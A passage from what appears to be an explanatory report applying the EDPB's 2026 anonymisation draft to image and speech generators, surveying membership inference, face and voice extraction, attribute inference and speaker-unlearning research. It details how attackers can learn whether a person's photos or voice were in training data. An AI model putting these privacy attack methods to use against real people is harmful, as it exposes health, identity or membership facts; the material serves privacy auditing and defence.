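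The generated faces were closer to the real ones for people whose pages had more readers, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53 across models. The models also differed. For the celebrity Casey Wilson, the average similarity to her photograph was above 0.37 for faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion XL and below 0.07 for faces from two versions of the newer Flux.

Alper and colleagues then tried to recognise memorised faces without photographs of the people. If a model has memorised the face that goes with a name, the four pictures it generates for that name should resemble one another and differ from the faces it generates for other names. A score combining these two signs ranked a real name above an invented one 86% of the time for the base version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 95% of the time for the more famous half of the real names. For the least famous tenth, it did so between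 41% and 56% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is mildly reassuring for private people, but neither team tested any. Hintersdorf and colleagues avoided them to protect their privacy, and even the most obscure person in NAMESAKES has a Wikipedia page. An average for obscure people can also hide one person whose captioned portrait appeared hundreds of times in the training data. The company has the captions, so it can check individuals by prompting the generator with the names attached to its most repeated photographs and comparing the results with the originals.

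### A face without a name

The woman can be identifiable even if the customer never learns her name, as long as he can distinguish her from others and treat her differently. Fritz and Pfleger read the draft as covering anyone who can be persistently recognised. In one of the Board's examples, several websites give an advertising company a code derived from each visitor's device. The company doesn't know who the visitors are, but the Board considers them identified or identifiable because the company can recognise them across sites and choose which advertisements they see.

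A face can serve as such a code outside the internet. A shopkeeper who loads the extracted portrait into a security camera system could have the woman turned away whenever she comes in, without knowing her name. She could not change her face as easily as her phone.

Still, a sharp portrait does not identify its subject to everyone who sees it. A customer in Lisbon might obtain the portrait of a woman in a Finnish village who has no other pictures online. He can tell her face apart from the others in his folder, but he cannot treat her differently unless he could realistically come across her or information about her. The portrait could therefore be anonymous for him, like the weights lent to the isolated laboratory, unless he is likely to pass it to someone who knows her.

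### A likeness that is partly wrong

Suppose a generator produces a picture of a real woman with the right features but the wrong hair, and makes her look ten years older. Under the EDPB's draft, information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, and this picture relates to her through its content. Whether it also identifies her depends on whether it is accurate enough for somebody to act on. The picture identifies her if her colleagues recognise her at once despite the wrong hair, but not if they fail to recognise her and recognition software ranks a thousand strangers as closer matches.

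Between these extremes, the company should not assume that errors in a generated face prevent linkage. The EDPB warns that it is typically difficult to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to do so. A face that looks wrong to a person may still give an embedding close to the original's. Slightly blurring or altering every generated face is therefore not a safe substitute for the comparison with people held out of the training data.

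An invented face can also become information about a real person through how somebody uses it. If a customer prompts a model with the name of a private person about whom it has learned nothing, then publishes the resulting face under that name, the post may be personal data about her, even though it is false. The post is no evidence that the weights contain anything about her, because the name came from the customer's prompt and the face from general patterns. Similarly, if the police run an invented face through a search and question the woman it happens to resemble, they are using the picture to make a decision about her. The picture then relates to her by its purpose and effect, even if none of her photographs were in the training data.

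## Inference: finding out who was in the training data

A generator can reveal something about the woman with the scarf without producing her portrait. Suppose a skin clinic trains a face generator on photographs of its patients. If someone with a holiday picture of her can tell from the model's behaviour that she was in the training data, they learn that she was a patient. This is membership inference, which the 2026 draft puts under the No Inference criterion.

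### What counts as an inference

Only specific and meaningful inferences breach the criterion. They must be liable to affect a particular person and must not rest on general knowledge alone. The EDPB's simplest example is the sentence "Green is a popular colour". Somebody could infer that Connor likes green, which is personal data about Connor, but the original sentence is still anonymous because it supports the same guess about everyone. Similarly, if a face generator gives most sixty-year-olds grey hair, guessing from this that a particular sixty-year-old has grey hair does not breach the criterion.

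The model has millions of weights, so the company can rarely trace how an inference came about and has to rely on the comparison with a version made without the person's records. The EDPB puts this comparison in symbols in a footnote. D is the original data, A is the process applied to it, and S is some fact about John Smith. D′ is D without any data about him. If people can infer S equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference does not come from his data. For the company, D is the photographs, A is the training, and A(D) is the finished weights. If the collection has five photographs of John Smith, D′ must leave out all five.

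A developer who has deleted the photographs cannot make the second version. In that case, the EDPB accepts a rebuttable presumption that an inference did not rely on the data, if the developer shows that general knowledge would have been enough to make it. This works for an inference about grey hair but helps little against membership inference, because general knowledge does not include the names of a clinic's patients.

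### Turning the comparison into an attack

A tester needs several models of each kind because training involves random choices. Two runs on the same photographs produce slightly different weights, so a difference between A(D) and A(D′) may be due to chance. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced such imitations of the target model, called shadow models, to attack classifiers. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) presented the first membership attacks on generative models, including GANs trained on faces.

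For a diffusion model, the attack starts with the model's squared error in estimating the noise added to a photograph. Training lowers this error, so it tends to be smaller for training photographs. The tester then measures the error in shadow models trained with the photograph ("in") and without it ("out"). In the version that Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed for classifiers, the result is a ratio,

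Λ = p(ℓ | in) / p(ℓ | out),

where ℓ is the error of the model under test and each p is how likely that error would be in one group of shadow models. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attack reports that the photograph was in the training data.

The "out" models matter because some pictures are easier than others for any model. Suppose the model under test trained on a crowded market scene but not on a portrait against a white wall. The portrait has an error of 0.02 in every model, whether or not the model trained on it. The market scene has an error of 0.10 in models that never trained on it and 0.08 in the model under test. An attack that flags every error below 0.05 wrongly flags the portrait and misses the market scene. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that setting the threshold separately for each item greatly improves these attacks.

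The company could use the same set of models to test all of its million people. If it trains 16 models, each on a random half of the people, each person's data will be in the training sets of about eight models and missing from about eight. Carlini and colleagues did this with 1,024 small models, trained on random subsets of a picture collection. For a large generator, even 16 training runs may cost too much, and a model trained on half the people only approximates the one the company wants to release.

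### Why average accuracy misleads

Many papers report an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members (items in the training data) and non-members. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack, which flags items with a low error as members, on a classifier trained on half of a collection of 50,000 pictures. The attack was right 60% of the time, but it could reliably identify only non-members. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest errors, which it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest errors were all non-members.

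Low average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. An attack that recognises one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else would be 50.05% accurate. That looks harmless, but the attack reveals that every person it recognises was in the training data. The AUC, another common measure, has the same weakness. It is the probability that the attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%.

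Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false positive rate, the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, and reporting the true positive rate, the share of members it finds. The simple attack found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, although it was 60% accurate. Their attack found about ten times as many members as earlier ones at low false positive rates. This measure also suits the law better than accuracy, because it shows whether an attacker can identify even a few people with confidence.

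### What a positive result is worth

Even a low false positive rate does not make a positive result reliable. Suppose someone tests 100,000 people with an attack that finds 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members.

| | 1% of the people were in the data | Half were in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Members the attack flags | 50 | 2,500 |
| Non-members the attack flags | 99 | 50 |
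| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 34% | 98% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which here is 5/0.1 = 50. Odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, and even odds become 50 to 1.

If the clinic has photographed 1% of the adults in its city, a stranger who runs the attack on random profile pictures will be wrong about two of every three people it flags. But a colleague who has seen the woman near the clinic, and already thought there was a 50% chance that she was a patient, can be nearly certain if the attack flags her. Neither learns much from a negative result, because the attack misses 95% of the patients.

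### Results for image generators

The attacks work best on models fine-tuned on a small collection. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of pictures and used the original model as the "out" model. Their score is

r = log ℓ_after − log ℓ_before,

the change in a picture's error caused by the fine-tuning. Pictures that are hard for one version are hard for the other, so the difficulty cancels out. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found between 97% and 99.8% of the members, without their captions. The attacker needs both versions of the model, but the original is often public.

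Even this attack would be unreliable in a wide search. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about half of those it flagged would be members.

Joseph and Hoshen also have a method that works when no earlier version is available. It compares the model's error on a picture at one noise level with the average of its errors at a higher and a lower level. A difficult picture raises the error at all three levels, while memorisation mainly lowers it at the middle one. On small diffusion models, the method found 62% of members in one collection of tiny pictures but only 12% and 10% in two others, again at a false positive rate of 1%. These models had trained on each picture about 4,000 times, so a large generator that trains on most pictures only once or twice should be much harder to attack.

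Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found two flaws in earlier evaluations. One is this heavy training. The other is that members and non-members often come from different collections. Earlier tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took members from its training set, LAION, and non-members from MS-COCO. On those pictures, two well-known attacks found 29% and 31% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. When Liang and You took the non-members from the same source as LAION, both attacks found 1.3%, hardly better than guessing.

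They also trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of picture apart without using the diffusion model. On the mismatched collections, it found 90% of the members and wrongly flagged 12% of the non-members. A successful attack on such data may therefore have detected only which collection a picture came from.

Attacks that train a classifier on the model's internal signals did better on the matched pictures, but were unreliable in another way. One of them seemed to separate members from non-members perfectly on the pictures used to set its threshold. On new pictures, it found 70% of members but also flagged 27% of non-members, so anyone who had trusted the first result would have wrongly accused the developer of using those pictures.

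Someone with access only to finished pictures can still try a weaker attack. *Privacy Threats in Stable Diffusion Models* (Cilloni, Fleming and Walter, 2023) reports an AUC of 60% on Stable Diffusion 2. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that rewords a picture's caption in several ways and generates pictures from each version. If the model trained on the picture, the results should stay close to it despite small changes to the caption, and if not, they should vary more. The AUC was about 66% for several versions of Stable Diffusion, and the attack found 14% to 18% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of membership by about three, so a 1% chance becomes about 3%.

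However, weak evidence is stronger when combined across pictures. When Qi and colleagues tested sets of 30 pictures instead of single ones, the AUC rose above 95%. Somebody with 30 photographs of the same woman might see a similar improvement, although they did not group the sets in their experiment by person.

Qi and colleagues also attacked Stable Diffusion 3.5 and closed models from OpenAI and Google. They used LAION pictures as members and Flickr photographs from 2025 or later as non-members. Liang and You warn about this kind of mismatch between the two groups. Qi and colleagues filtered the groups until a classifier could barely tell them apart, which helps, but they had no list of the closed models' training pictures to check their answers against.

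These averages are more reassuring for a typical photograph than for one that appears many times in the collection. For repeated photographs, the results for heavily trained models are the better guide. The company should therefore report results for its most repeated photographs separately.

### Testing for a person instead of a photograph

Most of these attacks test whether a particular picture was in the training data, whereas the EDPB's comparison removes everything about a person. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the company has five similar photographs of the woman and tests one of them. Models trained without that photograph still have the other four and may fit it almost as well. The attack then finds no difference, although the model has learned a great deal about her.

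*Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) draws this distinction for face recognition models, where several studies already examine whether any image of a person was in the training data. The attacker doesn't need the training photographs to test this. *Fingerprint Membership and Identity Inference Against Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) describes earlier work that looked at how tightly a network grouped pictures of the same person. Tight grouping indicated that the person was in the training data, even when those particular pictures were not. Researchers have run similar tests on speakers' voices.

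For GANs, *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* proposes an attack that needs only generated faces from the model. The attacker trains a face classifier on photographs of the people they are interested in, runs it on the generator's output, and looks for people who appear suspiciously often. The attacker's photographs can be completely different from those used to train the generator, as long as some of the people are the same.

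In *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Vora, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) tested diffusion models trained on two collections of faces. The researchers masked parts of a face, let the model reconstruct the picture, and measured how large and how variable the errors were across several photographs of the same person. With eight photographs per person, the AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 for one collection and 0.77 to 0.90 for the other.

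These results suggest that the attack can work, but they are not very solid. Vora and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model and did not report true positives at a low false positive rate. They say in one place that the same person could appear in both the training data and the held-back pictures, and in another that nobody did. In the collection with the better results, fewer than a third of the people have more than one photograph, so most could not have supplied eight. The company could run a cleaner test by excluding some people from the training data, as it would for the linkage test, and attacking with photographs not used in training.

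### Can an outsider prove that a model used their photographs?

Suppose the woman wants to convince a judge that a developer used her portrait. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such an attack cannot prove this. She would have to show that the attack's result would be very unlikely if the developer had not used her portrait. To know that, she would need models trained without it, and she has neither the training data nor the money to train them.

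She could try to measure the false positive rate on pictures that the developer certainly did not use, such as photographs taken after the training. But new photographs differ from old ones in other ways, which is the mismatch problem again. Even with a perfectly matched set, the false positive rate for other people's portraits may differ from the rate for hers. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, in which half of all models trained without her portrait happen to fit it well, while none fits any other outsider's portrait. A test on the other portraits would show no false positives, although the false positive rate for hers is one half.

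She could also compare the published portrait with unpublished shots from the same session. But other people may have reposted or edited the published one, and the developer may have trained the model on those versions without collecting the original. This matters in a dispute over one particular file, but less in data protection, because a cropped repost of her portrait is still information about her.

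Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks frequently flag non-members that closely resemble a member. This gives an accused developer another defence, because it can demonstrate the weakness in court to discredit the evidence. With faces, the flagged picture may be a different photograph of a woman in the training data, in which case the attack has still correctly revealed that the data includes her. But the picture may instead show her sister, who may not be in the data at all.

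The argument is convincing for accusations by outsiders, but it doesn't excuse the company from testing. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) separates such accusations from audits that a model's owner runs before release. The company has the photographs, knows who is in them, and can leave some people out of the training data or train smaller models to measure false positives. Data can also fail the anonymity test without proof that would satisfy a court, since an insurer or a jealous former partner may act on much weaker evidence.

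Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence. One is extraction, because it is practically impossible for a model to produce a long or detailed copy by chance. The other two, watermarks and random "canaries", must be prepared before publication. For example, a photographer could make 1,000 almost identical versions of a portrait, publish one at random, and keep the rest. Later she ranks all the versions by how well the model fits them. If the developer never used the portrait, the chance that the published version ranks among the best k is at most k/1,000, so it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. However, resizing the images before training might erase the differences between versions, and the method cannot help people whose pictures are already online.

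If the attack fails to find the woman, that does not prove that she was absent from the training data either. Joseph and Hoshen make the same point about their own method.

### When membership matters

Membership inference breaches No Inference only if it reveals something meaningful. Veale and colleagues had argued that a model is personal data if it reveals anyone's presence in a dataset. The EDPB writes more cautiously that membership inference may be the first step towards other inferences or may itself reveal information about someone.

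Finding out that a photograph was in the training data clearly reveals something about the clinic's patients, provided that the attacker knows where the photographs came from. It reveals much less when the training data is a large web scrape. According to *Unveiling Structural Memorization* (2024), the first version of Stable Diffusion trained on about 2.32 billion captioned pictures. If someone who already has the woman's staff portrait discovers that it was among them, they learn mainly that the portrait was once on the web, which they could probably have found out with an image search. The discovery would be more serious if the attacker knew that the picture had been online only briefly, or only in a forum for people with a certain illness.

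How much membership reveals therefore depends on how selective the collection is. It reveals little if the company took its 5 million photographs from staff pages, but if they came from a dating website, it shows that someone was looking for a partner, perhaps while married. Keeping the source secret would help only until a journalist or former employee disclosed it.

The requirement is probably better read as covering only information that matters in itself, beyond the fact that the developer processed the person's data. The draft's wording arguably also covers membership in a web scrape, because it does not limit the effect to a harmful one. Discovering that a developer used her pictures affects the woman's rights, since if she can show it, she can complain to a regulator or ask for their deletion. But if this were enough, nearly every successful membership inference would be meaningful,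 and the requirement would exclude almost nothing.

Knowing that someone was in the training data can also reveal other information about them. In one EDPB example, a chart shows diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. It names nobody, but anyone who knows those three facts about a woman, and knows that she was in the data, may be able to read off her diagnosis. The research institute in another example considered its patient table safe partly because nobody with access would know who was in it. If the institute also published a model trained on photographs of the same patients, membership inference could reveal who was in the table. The institute would then need to reassess the table, even though its contents had not changed.

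### Deducing other facts about a person

Attribute inference from a memorised portrait may require only looking at it. The picture may show a skin condition, a religious symbol or a hospital bed, and a street sign in the background may reveal where the woman lives. The EDPB gives a similar example in which a phone's daily movements reveal its owner's home and workplace. It also cautions that people can almost always add something to a record by applying general facts, so the kind of information they add matters. Inferring that the woman probably owns a phone reveals nothing specific to her.

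A harder case arises when the attacker has an ordinary picture and the model supplies what is missing. Suppose the woman's scarf covers her left cheek in a holiday photograph. The attacker erases the scarf and lets the model fill in the gap, and a birthmark appears. The with-and-without comparison can show whether the birthmark comes from her photographs. For a single fact, the difference is

P(correct | A(D)) − P(correct | A(D′)).

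If the birthmark appears in eight of ten attempts with the released model, and in one of ten with a model trained without her photographs, the difference is 0.7. If she wears sunglasses and both models give her brown eyes eight times out of ten, the difference is zero. The guess may well be right, but it comes from what the models have learned about faces in general. Ganev and De Cristofaro exclude such guesses because a generative model is meant to preserve general patterns, and forbidding every deduction from them would defeat the model's purpose.

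The same comparison works for names. If the prompt "Anna Virtanen at work" produces a woman in a nurse's uniform, the model may have learned her job from a caption, or it may put many women in nurses' uniforms. If the model trained without her data also produces the uniform, the inference that she is a nurse rests only on a stereotype, even if it is correct.

An attacker usually has no second model and must judge from the output whether the birthmark is real. Repeating the attempt helps, as it does with extracted portraits. A mark of the same shape in the same place in eight of ten attempts was probably memorised, while ten different marks were probably invented. If the attacker cannot tell, the guess does not breach the criterion even if it is right, like the one correct salary in the EDPB's example.

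## Applying the three criteria to speech models

Suppose the company also trains a speech synthesiser on recordings of 10,000 people. A speaker's words and manner of speaking can identify them, as can their voice. If a woman phoning a clinic mentions that she lives above the bakery in Rue Haute and that her son had a kidney transplant in May, a neighbour could identify her from a transcript.

A speaker's accent or habit of pausing before every name might identify them even after software has changed their voice. Voice anonymisation alters recordings to hide who is speaking. According to Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, most methods mainly target timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice, and often don't address rhythm, speaking style or accent.

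What a model might retain also depends on its task. A synthesiser is the most likely to retain a voice. A speech recogniser, which turns recordings into text, is more likely to retain words. An audio language model, which answers questions about recordings, could retain either.

### How software compares two voices

Speaker matching works much like face matching, except that the network learns to ignore what the person is saying. The network analyses a recording in short slices and combines the results into one embedding. The embedding has the same length whether the clip lasts two seconds or ten minutes, but it is less reliable for short clips.

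Researchers usually summarise the software's accuracy as an equal error rate. They adjust the threshold until the software accepts strangers as often as it rejects the right person. At an equal error rate of 10%, it accepts 10 of every 100 pairs of clips from different people and rejects 10 of every 100 pairs from the same person. Guessing gives 50%, so a developer of voice anonymisation wants a high rate.

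The equal error rate is a poor measure of privacy because no sensible attacker would use the threshold at which it is measured. At an equal error rate of about 10%, a search of 10,000 strangers would falsely match about 1,000 of them. As with membership inference, results at a low false positive rate matter more. *VoxGuard* (Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) found that better-informed attacks could be orders of magnitude stronger at low false positive rates while the equal error rate stayed similar.

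### Why a good imitation proves little

With older synthesisers, it was easy to tell whether the model held a speaker's voice. The system in *VoiceLoop* (2017) keeps a lookup table with a separate embedding for each person in the training data, so it fails No Record Isolation even on the literal reading that lets most model weights pass. Anyone with the file can pick an entry and have any text read out in that person's voice. *Speaker Generation* (2021) reports that most neural synthesisers at the time could still speak only in the voices of their training speakers.

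Many current systems can imitate voices that were not in their training data, and some need only a three-second sample. A convincing imitation of the clinic's caller therefore does not show that her voice was in the training data.

In August 2024 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o, a chatbot that can speak, had on rare occasions during testing switched without being asked to a voice resembling the user's. This is not evidence that the model had memorised training data, because it had just received the user's speech as input. A model that can continue a conversation as audio can also continue it in the user's voice, even if it never trained on recordings of that person.

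It would also be evidence of memorisation if a model produced a training speaker's voice when nobody had supplied a sample of it, or if it imitated someone better than it would have without their recordings in its training data.

Kim, Kim and colleagues made the second comparison in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), a study of how to make models forget. They trained the synthesiser VoiceBox on 50,000 hours of English speech, then trained it again from scratch without ten of the speakers. Given samples of those ten speakers' voices, the first model produced imitations with an average similarity of 0.708 to the real voices, compared with 0.687 for the second model. Two different people score about 0.17 on this scale. Similarity also fell from 0.649 to 0.643 for speakers from a separate test collection, so part of the small difference for the ten speakers may come from chance variation between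 training runs.

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) report similar figures for another synthesiser, F5-TTS, in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*. It scored 0.657 for speakers it had trained on and 0.668 for speakers it had not, though the two groups came from different collections.

On average, then, these models gained little from training on a particular person's speech. But each of the ten speakers in the VoiceBox experiment had only about 20 minutes of speech, or one part in 150,000 of the collection. The result is therefore weak evidence about a podcaster with 300 hours in the training data.

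### Singling out: voices and words that come back

No one seems to have repeated the large extraction experiments on image generators with speech synthesisers, but the company could. VoiceBox can generate speech from text alone, and the voice then depends on the random noise it starts from. The company could generate 100,000 such voices and compare them with its training speakers and with speakers held out of training, as in the test for faces. If far more of the voices matched training speakers than held-out speakers, the model would be reproducing people's voices without being given a sample of them.

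The nearest published work concerns generators of sound effects and music. *Generation or Replication* (2023) reports a search for copies in the output of TANGO, a text-to-audio model, in which manual checks confirmed roughly 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 training samples. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports a similar check of another generator. Its developers listened to the outputs closest to the training data, including some from 11,000 random training prompts, and found no copies. Neither paper gives a rate for speech. Even for audio in general, *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes research on memorisation as "limited".

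The evidence for speech recognisers is better, but it concerns words rather than voices. In a noise masking attack, the attacker covers part of a recording, such as a spoken name, with noise and asks the model for a transcript. A model that trained on the recording may fill the gap with the word it memorised. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, extended this attack to speech encoders, which convert recordings into numbers for other software to use. They fine-tuned an encoder into a recogniser and recovered private information from the encoder's original training recordings, even though it had never received transcripts of them. The attacker must be able to fine-tune the encoder, so the method suits published weights better than a query service.

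A correct transcript is usually weak evidence of memorisation, because a good recogniser also transcribes speech it has never met. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, got round this by planting artificial recordings in the training data. Each consisted of seven random words at four times normal speed, which the models could not transcribe unless they had trained on that recording. The researchers then ranked each planted recording by transcription accuracy against N similar ones that the model had not trained on, and calculated its

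exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank.

Each additional point of exposure halves the rank. With N = 20,000, a recording ranked first has the maximum exposure of about 14.3. The larger of two recognisers almost always reached this maximum for recordings planted 16 times. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports a later experiment in which recordings planted only once had an average exposure of 4.8, or roughly the top 4%.

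A recogniser can therefore memorise a recording after a single appearance. The experiments used speech at four times normal speed, so they do not measure how often this happens with ordinary calls. Wang and colleagues also knew of no work that had reconstructed training audio from a recogniser. But a recogniser that returned the sentence about the bakery and the transplant would single out the caller even without reproducing her voice.

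### Linkability: matching a voice to a named recording

If a synthesiser produced a training speaker's voice without being given a sample of it, a stranger would still need to match the voice to a recording that names the speaker, such as a podcast or a conference talk. Research on voice anonymisation shows how well software can do this. *Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) turns two of the 2014 criteria, singling out and linkability, into measurements for speech. The French data protection authority validated these measurements.

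Their linkability score is the share of test speakers whose correct match gets the highest similarity among all candidates. They tested one standard anonymisation system on recordings from Common Voice, a public collection. The table gives the results when the attacker has one utterance from each test speaker. The informed attacker has the same anonymisation software and has trained the matching program on its output.

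| | 20 candidates | 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 82% | 35% |
| Anonymised recordings, informed attacker | 77% | 21% |
| Guessing | 5% | 0.01% |

With 10,000 candidates, the informed attacker was still about 2,000 times as successful as someone guessing. With more utterances per speaker, the attacker linked up to 96% of the anonymised voices, about as many as with the original recordings. The equal error rate barely changed across these conditions, so a developer who reported only that figure would have missed that a long conversation is easier to link to a speaker than a single sentence.

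The singling-out score follows Cohen and Nissim's definition. The attacker's description is "a voice at least this similar to this embedding", with the threshold set so that it fits one speaker in N on average. An attacker would then succeed by luck 37% of the time. With one utterance per speaker, the original, undisguised recordings scored 57% in small groups but only 38%, close to chance, in the largest group, which had thousands of voices. A score near 37% is therefore reassuring only if the attacker had plenty of speech from each person.

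A badly trained matching program can also make voices look safer than they are. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) reports a case where this exaggerated the protection by 74%. The company should train its matching program on speech from its own synthesiser, because otherwise a low match rate may mean only that the program performs poorly on synthetic speech. The company should also generate the test voices without samples, because a sample would itself create the link.

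### Inference: was this person's voice in the training data?

Vauquier and colleagues leave out the inference criterion. They argue that software can extract only a few attributes from speech, with limited accuracy, and that an attacker would need a table of those attributes for every candidate. This is a reasonable argument that attackers are unlikely to identify people that way, but the criterion also covers learning something new about a person the attacker already knows. Tsaprazlis and colleagues recovered gender and accent almost perfectly from anonymised speech. An attacker who knows the speaker will usually know their gender already, but the accent can reveal where the speaker grew up.

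Membership in the training data can reveal more about a person than that their voice was used, as with the skin clinic's photographs. If a helpline for gamblers fine-tunes a speech synthesiser on its recorded calls, an employer who detects that an employee's voice was in the training data learns that the employee called the helpline.

*SLMIA-SR* (2023) introduced membership tests for a speaker, rather than a single recording, in speaker-recognition systems. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) developed one for speech synthesisers. The attacker needs a few clips of the person and the ability to query the model. The attacker submits each clip as the voice sample and its transcript as the text, so that the model tries to repeat the clip. Software then compares the generated speech with the originals. An unusually close imitation suggests that the model was trained on that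 speaker.

Cai and colleagues tested three synthesisers they had fine-tuned on two collections of British and other English accents. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1. In one typical setting, with three clips per person, the attack found 85% of the training speakers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. A positive result would then raise the probability that the employee was a training speaker from 1% to about 46%. The attack found about 47% of training speakers with only one clip and about 95% with seven to nine clips.

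Each of these models was trained on fewer than 50 people, most of whom contributed far more speech than a typical person does to a web collection. The researchers also drew the attacker's clips from the same pool of recordings as the training data, so the models had probably trained on some of those clips. As with faces, the company should test with recordings that it left out of training.

They also tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular recording was in the training data. The attacker needs the exact recording and its transcript, and has to fine-tune a similar model for comparison. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 28% of the training recordings in the same setting. It identified 41% of those with little silence and 13% of those that were mostly silence. It also worked when the recordings outside the training data came from speakers who were in it, so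 it was detecting more than a familiar voice.

These results make the VoiceBox experiment less reassuring. In Cai and colleagues' tests, training speakers scored on average only about 0.04 higher than other speakers, and that difference was enough to identify most of the training speakers. Retraining VoiceBox without ten speakers lowered their similarity by 0.021. The two teams used different matching software, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a small average difference does not rule out a successful attack.

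Stopping the fine-tuning early helped somewhat, but the attack still found 54% of the training speakers. With differential privacy, it found fewer than 2%, hardly better than guessing, though Cai and colleagues warn that this protection typically makes the generated speech worse.

Audio language models seem harder to attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested two open models whose training data is public. On the LibriSpeech collection, their attack on one model had an AUC of 0.94. But a simple classifier that never used the model reached 0.998 from differences in sound between the training and test recordings. On a collection of business speech without such differences, the attack scored 0.51 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

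Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these models memorise the combination of a voice and its words, because the little signal they found disappeared when a synthetic voice read the same text. The clearest drop for speech was on VoxPopuli, where the scores for the two models fell from 0.62 and 0.68 to about 0.49. However, the classifier that never used the model scored 0.67 on that collection, so the synthetic voice may only have removed the differences between recordings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models had memorised anyone.

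Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioTrace*, avoided this problem by choosing the training data themselves. They collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026 and fine-tuned three older models on some of them. Their attacker has the recording but not the questions and answers that the developer paired with it. The attack has the model generate and answer questions about the recording, then measures the model's confidence in its answers. The AUC was about 0.60. The attack also requires the model's word probabilities, which a query service does not have to reveal.

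### Making a model forget a speaker

A speaker may want the company's synthesiser to stop imitating her. Deleting her recordings and retraining the model does little to prevent this, so researchers have tried training models not to imitate particular speakers. Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox to produce random voices when given samples from the ten speakers. The similarity between its output and the speakers' voices fell from 0.708 to 0.169, about the level for strangers, while its imitations of other people were almost as good as before. They also measured how random the substitute voices were, because someone could reverse a fixed change, such as a lower pitch.

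The method worked less well on F5-TTS, where Lee and colleagues found that it reduced similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510. Their own method reached 0.477 by suppressing a speaker's characteristics while the model generates speech, and it also worked for people the model had never trained on. But it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can skip the suppression. The company also has to keep an embedding of everyone who opts out, and if it uses the embeddings to recognise those people, it is processing biometric data.

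In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress larger groups of speakers in a third synthesiser, StyleTTS2. They measured how often an imitation of a speaker they wanted to keep was closer to that speaker's real voice than an imitation of a suppressed speaker was to theirs. Their best methods scored 95% for one suppressed speaker, 77% for 15 and 64% for 100, where 50% means that suppression made no difference. Speakers from the training data were somewhat harder to suppress than others. This may mean that the model had retained something about them, but the groups were small and came from different parts of the collection.

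They also report that the substitute voices often closely resembled somebody else on the list, which they call identity leakage. When the list had 15 names, the highest similarity averaged 0.91, above their software's 0.86 threshold for a match. But the original model scored the same 0.91 with 15 people it had never been trained on, so much of the resemblance is probably due to chance or a weakness of the matching software.

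Forgetting, in this sense, is a different goal from anonymity. Retraining without a woman's recordings removes her data, but the model can still imitate her from a sample of her voice. Training the model to refuse her voice stops the imitation, but the weights then encode a response specific to her. Someone with a clip of her could notice that the synthesiser imitates other people but not her, and infer that she had asked the company to suppress her voice. Refusing her voice could therefore make her easier to single out. The company should report similarity scores as evidence that the model does not imitate her, and test separately whether the weights reveal anything about her.

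### Claiming anonymity on thin evidence

Researchers have extracted recognisable portraits from several image generators and traced how repetition leads to copying. For speech synthesisers, the strongest evidence comes from membership tests on models fine-tuned on a few dozen people reading prepared English sentences. There is little evidence on spontaneous speech or other languages. The evidence on large general-purpose synthesisers includes only one retraining experiment, with ten speakers.

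This gap does not help a developer who wants to claim that a speech model is anonymous. The EDPB expects regulators to review the documentation a developer uses to demonstrate anonymity, and says this can cover resistance to state-of-the-art attacks. Because few people have tried to extract voices, resisting the published attacks is weaker evidence of anonymity for a speech model than for an image generator.

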